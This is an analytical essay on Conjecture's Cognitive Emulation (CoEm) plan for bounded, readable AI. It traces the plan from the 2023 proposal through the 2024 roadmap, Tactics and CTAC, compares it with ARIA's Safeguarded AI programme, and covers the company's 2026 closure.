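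But customers also reward companies for removing limits. Mateusz describes this problem with Tool AI, which Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed in 2012. Tool AI would answer questions and recommend actions, like a far more capable Google Maps, and leave people to carry them out. Critics objected that an AI that acts on its own is more useful in many fields, so owners would be tempted to relax the rules. The same applies to a CoEm, since the loop that makes it dangerous also lets it do more work.

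Regulation could protect a safer product from stronger competitors. One reader thought CoEm's limit would translate easily into a law that an AI may not do anything you couldn't pay an employee to do. The 100 fast copies in the earlier example would comply with that law, so legislators would also have to restrict the number and speed of copies. Leahy wanted governments to go much further, and told Clearer Thinking that they should stop the race to AGI. He later wrote on LessWrong that, however good the technical research is, we will all die unless something prevents reckless developers from building such systems.

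A former Conjecture intern gave a different account of the strategy in February 2024, after members of the company had commented on a draft. Most safety researchers try to limit the burden their methods place on AI companies because they expect companies to reject burdensome ones. According to the intern, CoEm can impose a larger burden because it rests on the assumption that its builders fully control how they make their AI and that international enforcement keeps unsafe competitors out. Its short-term aim was only to show that bounded systems are possible. The company could then point to CoEm as an alternative whenever people treated ever larger black boxes as the normal way to develop AI. Builders could also move toward the goal gradually, by using smaller language models and shifting more of the reasoning into short steps that people can verify.

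A reader asked the intern what would happen if most developers switched to CoEm and a few carried on with black boxes. The intern replied that the plan assumes enforcement against them. This is consistent, but it makes competitiveness depend on international politics. It also weakens the argument for CoEm in particular, because governments able to stop every unsafe project would also give other slow approaches to safety more time.

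Mateusz hopes for a similar change in what developers consider acceptable, but thinks it might come about if bounded systems proved viable with little loss of short-term profit. That would again require a competitive product. The *Response* asked whether CoEm was "just another horse entering the race", and Leahy's plan to trade the wealth it produced for promises not to build AGI seems to fit that description. His rivals would have little reason to accept unless Conjecture could offer them more than they expected to gain from building AGI themselves.

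## How far did Cognitive Emulation get?

Conjecture tried to turn CoEm into a commercial product. In the two years after its original post, it described the systems in more practical terms, said it was working with business customers, and released a programming platform that the public could try.

### Workflows and perfect accuracy

In July 2023, Conjecture described its plan more plainly in *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation*. The company would train language models for specific, predictable tasks and use them sparingly, alongside other components. Builders would combine these into "AI macros", reusable routines that each automate a piece of real work in steps that users can read and edit. The program imagined earlier, which ranks a hospital's suppliers, would be one such macro. With a library of macros, builders could move on to harder workflows.

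This partly answered the question of what the building blocks were. Conjecture also listed what it would avoid, including ever-larger general models, autonomous agents and swarms of agents. It accepted gradient descent, the usual method of training a network through many small corrections, as a way for a system to learn about the world. But Conjecture would not use it to shape a system's behaviour from end to end, because nobody understands the goals this produces.

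Most of the difficulty is in what Conjecture called a "meta-system", which would include a human and would "reliably build a submodule that solves" any task at human level. Doing that would take good engineering skills and expertise in every field, so the meta-system would need much of the ability that makes AGI hard to build. Conjecture did not explain how it would work or how much of the work the human would do. Conjecture also called CoEm the only AI architecture it knew of that limits a system's capabilities and makes it reason in ways people can understand, but linked only to three of its own posts and to no test of either property.

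By February 2024, Conjecture was "all in on CoEm". In a post for the company's second anniversary, Leahy wrote that the first ideas dated from late summer 2022 and that it had taken another year after early 2023 to be sure of the direction, so the 2023 proposal came out well before the company was certain of it. He also described the method more specifically than before. Conjecture split cognitive tasks into primitive building blocks, then used new kinds of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), synthetic data and surrounding software to make hybrid systems that performed each block "with perfect accuracy". It then combined the blocks into more complex tasks. Leahy wrote that a CoEm might be a worse poet than GPT-4 but would do ten simple tasks in order every time.

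Such high accuracy matters because errors accumulate. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and failures are independent, a ten-step job succeeds about 90% of the time and a hundred-step job only about 37%. Perfect accuracy is also very hard to demonstrate. Even 3,000 representative trials without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that a component fails less than about once in 1,000 attempts. At that rate, a hundred-step job would still fail almost 10% of the time.

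Leahy added that a CoEm that had managed a task once could repeat it any number of times without making a mistake. Developers can make most software repeat itself exactly on identical inputs, but it would be extraordinary for a system never to make a mistake on new ones. A system that reads one invoice correctly may misread the next because the supplier has put the total somewhere else. Leahy did not say which inputs count as the same task, and he gave no error rates. He wrote that Conjecture was already working with its first enterprise customers, but did not name any.

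### The diagnosis behind the 2024 roadmap

Conjecture published its most detailed plan, *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, on 2 December 2024. Leahy and Alfour (2024) argued that developers should treat AI as a software problem. They used "cognitive software" to mean programs that carry out the sort of instructions you could write on paper for an intern, but that programmers cannot yet express in ordinary code.

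Leahy and Alfour compared current AI to the code behind Oracle's database, which a former employee had described online. The employee said the code runs to millions of lines and depends on thousands of settings that interact in undocumented ways. After every change, engineers have to run millions of tests, which takes days. Leahy and Alfour thought AI developers were even worse off, because Oracle's engineers can at least test one part of the program by itself. AI developers run evaluations on a whole model and may find that improving one score has lowered another.

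The story is second-hand, but its contrast between testing parts and testing a whole model is fair. But although people can read any line of Oracle's code, apparently nobody understands the whole program. A CoEm built from thousands of readable macros could end up the same way.

Leahy and Alfour also argued that the problem would keep getting worse. Ordinary software becomes so complicated that its developers can no longer add features or fix faults, a state they called "software senescence". This limits how far people can extend a program they don't understand. AI developers have no such limit, because they can make a model more capable by adding data and computing power without learning anything about how it works. Leahy and Alfour compared the result to cancer and blamed it for much of the low-quality material on the internet.

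Their argument about responsibility doesn't depend on claims about AGI. Suppose a programmer at Facebook added a line of code that made an ethnic minority's posts less visible. A court could find the line, the person who wrote it and the managers who approved it. If a trained network had learned to do the same thing, the company could blame "The Algorithm". Readable systems would therefore have some value even if Conjecture never managed to keep their abilities at human level.

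### Five phases

The roadmap has five phases, though Leahy and Alfour expected some of the work to happen in parallel. The first was infrastructure. Conjecture's researchers had found that poor tools slowed them more than a shortage of ideas, so the company built Tactics, an online platform for writing and running programs that call language models. Tactics handled databases, user accounts and the connection to the model. A single line of code could prompt a model to name a fluffy mammal, and other software could use the finished program, called a tactic, immediately.

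For the second phase, Conjecture was developing CTAC (Cognitive TACtics), which was partly a programming language and partly a way of writing prompts. The inspiration was Ltac, a language for directing the theorem prover Coq. In Ltac, a single keyword lets a mathematician try a proof step and undo all its effects if it fails. Conjecture wanted similar commands for AI. Its proposals included "reflect", which would have a system comment on a record of what it had just done, and "reify", which would turn such a record into a new tactic. Leahy and Alfour called the existing language an early proof of concept, "far, far from feature complete".

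The third phase, horizontal scaling, meant covering more tasks without making any of them much harder. The main example was Voyager, a system developed outside Conjecture in which GPT-4 plays Minecraft by writing short programs. It saves the programs that work and reuses them in later ones, so much of what it learns is in code that people can read. Leahy and Alfour wanted people to be able to review such code before it runs, pause it while it runs and examine the record afterwards.

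They pointed out that Voyager's library soon became messy. Early programs had sensible general purposes, such as crafting a chest, but later ones included "mineFiveCoalOresV2". Conjecture planned to prevent this with measures of complexity and better debugging tools, some of which it had built but not released. One existing measure, cyclomatic complexity, counts the independent paths through a program. Reviewers can use it to find code that is hard to follow, but they learn little from it about what the code can do, since even a very short program can delete a hospital's records. Leahy and Alfour thought a system like Voyager needed little more than readable code and such measures to be bounded. That seems too optimistic, because bounding a system also requires knowing what all its programs could do together.

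The fourth phase, vertical scaling, meant making individual parts capable of harder tasks. Developers would add a piece of knowledge to a model, check how the model generalised from it, and undo the change if they disliked the result. Ideally they would start from an "Empty Language Model", trained on patterns but not on facts, so they would know everything they had put in. Conjecture could not afford to train one, so it worked on fine-tuning existing models. It wanted to predict what a model would learn from a set of facts and to stop the model from picking up anything else, such as human psychology from the comments programmers leave in their code.

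Leahy and Alfour called this research "highly speculative" but also claimed "significant progress" and thought they knew "how to get all the way". They gave no experiments or measurements to support these claims. They also conceded that nobody can know everything an existing pretrained model contains and that reverse engineering one "seems hopeless". This is a serious problem for the first three phases, which use such models. Until developers have something like an Empty Language Model, they can restrict a component's actions without being sure of its capabilities.

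CoEm itself was the fifth phase. Builders would use the tools they had collected for writing and scaling cognitive programs to write programs that emulate human thinking. A major milestone would be recording mathematicians' proof techniques, which often spread by word of mouth, in a form that software could reuse. Leahy and Alfour said they had a lot to share about what human cognition is and how to achieve it, but that this "will have to wait for another day".

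### How the plan had changed

In 2023 CoEm was the whole proposal, and in early 2024 Conjecture was fully committed to it. Less than ten months later it was the last and most speculative stage of a larger plan. This looks like a retreat, though it may have been partly a change of labels. Leahy and Alfour said Conjecture had already done "a fair amount" of work on phases 4 and 5, and Conjecture called the platform "the foundation of Cognitive Emulation" on its product page, *Tactics*. Splitting tasks into readable steps had also been part of CoEm from the beginning.

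The purpose changed more clearly. The 2023 post presented CoEms mainly as a way to speed up alignment research before anyone deployed AGI. The roadmap presented them as a way to make software better and safer for everyone, and Leahy and Alfour did not propose using them to solve alignment. They still argued that human-like systems would suit existing institutions and conceded that people could misuse CoEms. They also said the plan depended on the world choosing not to go straight for superintelligence, and referred readers to a separate policy plan, *A Narrow Path*, for how to arrange that.

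The roadmap was much less vague than the original post because it gave an order of work, so readers could disagree with particular steps. Its subtitle described a plan "for 2025 and beyond", but none of the phases had a deadline or a result that would show the phase was complete.

### What people could try

Anyone could sign up for Tactics and write a program in CTAC. Later in December 2024, Conjecture published tutorials for two small projects, a text-based game and a copy of *Infinite Craft*, a browser game in which players combine things and a language model invents the result. Such tutorials are a reasonable way to introduce a platform but a weak test of CoEm, because an unexpected answer does no harm in these games and may even be desirable. A better test would have used the same language model for the same office tasks with and without Conjecture's tools, and compared the mistakes with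 a prediction made beforehand.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, asked for something close to this from teams with a related aim. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme was meant to produce AI with mathematical safety guarantees. ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (April 2025), offered up to five teams a total of £1 million to prepare bids for a single £18 million grant for the machine-learning work. Bidders would have to propose a numerical measure for each of four technical objectives, measure how well off-the-shelf tools already scored, and forecast their own progress over two years. The forecasts had to allow for general improvements in AI, so that a team could not take credit for better models made by others.

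ARIA also expected that the work could be misused and wanted strict rules on what the winner could release. It therefore saw no conflict between protecting a method and measuring its progress, although bidders would have given their figures to ARIA and not necessarily to the public. Conjecture could have set similar targets for CoEm.

ARIA never completed this part of the programme. In November 2025, it explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* that frontier AI had advanced so quickly that expanding the programme's mathematical toolkit would do more good than paying for specialised AI systems to use it. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page now lists the machine-learning call as cancelled. The project was well funded and had clear measures, but its rivals still moved too fast for it, which was also the main worry about CoEm's timing.

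### The end of the company

In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was winding down. He was becoming US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit he had previously advised, which campaigns to prevent human extinction from superintelligent AI. In June, Conjecture's website still described "a dedicated team of researchers and engineers" working on language models and CoEm, but the page was presumably out of date. The closure alone doesn't show that the method had failed, since a company can close while its research is still promising.

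For each of the main questions from 2023, the table shows what Conjecture said in its posts and web pages of 2023 and 2024, and what it gave outsiders to check.

| Question from 2023 | Conjecture's later answer | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| What is the method? | Split tasks into small steps, carry them out with specially trained language models and ordinary code, and join them into workflows. The account of human cognition was to come later. | Early versions of Tactics and CTAC |
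| Which component comes first? | Infrastructure, followed by a programming language. Emulating human thinking is the last phase. | Tactics, though it is a tool for building a CoEm and reproduces no part of human reasoning |
| How can anyone test that a system is bounded? | People review the code before, during and after a run, with help from measures of complexity. | The proposed checks, which came without a threshold or a trial result |
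| Can it compete with ordinary AI? | Businesses want reliability more than brilliance, and the world must choose not to rush to superintelligence. | A statement that Conjecture had enterprise customers, without names or sales figures |
| What evidence is there that it works? | Building blocks have "perfect accuracy", and research on controlled teaching has made "significant progress". | Two game tutorials, but no error rates or experiments to support either claim |
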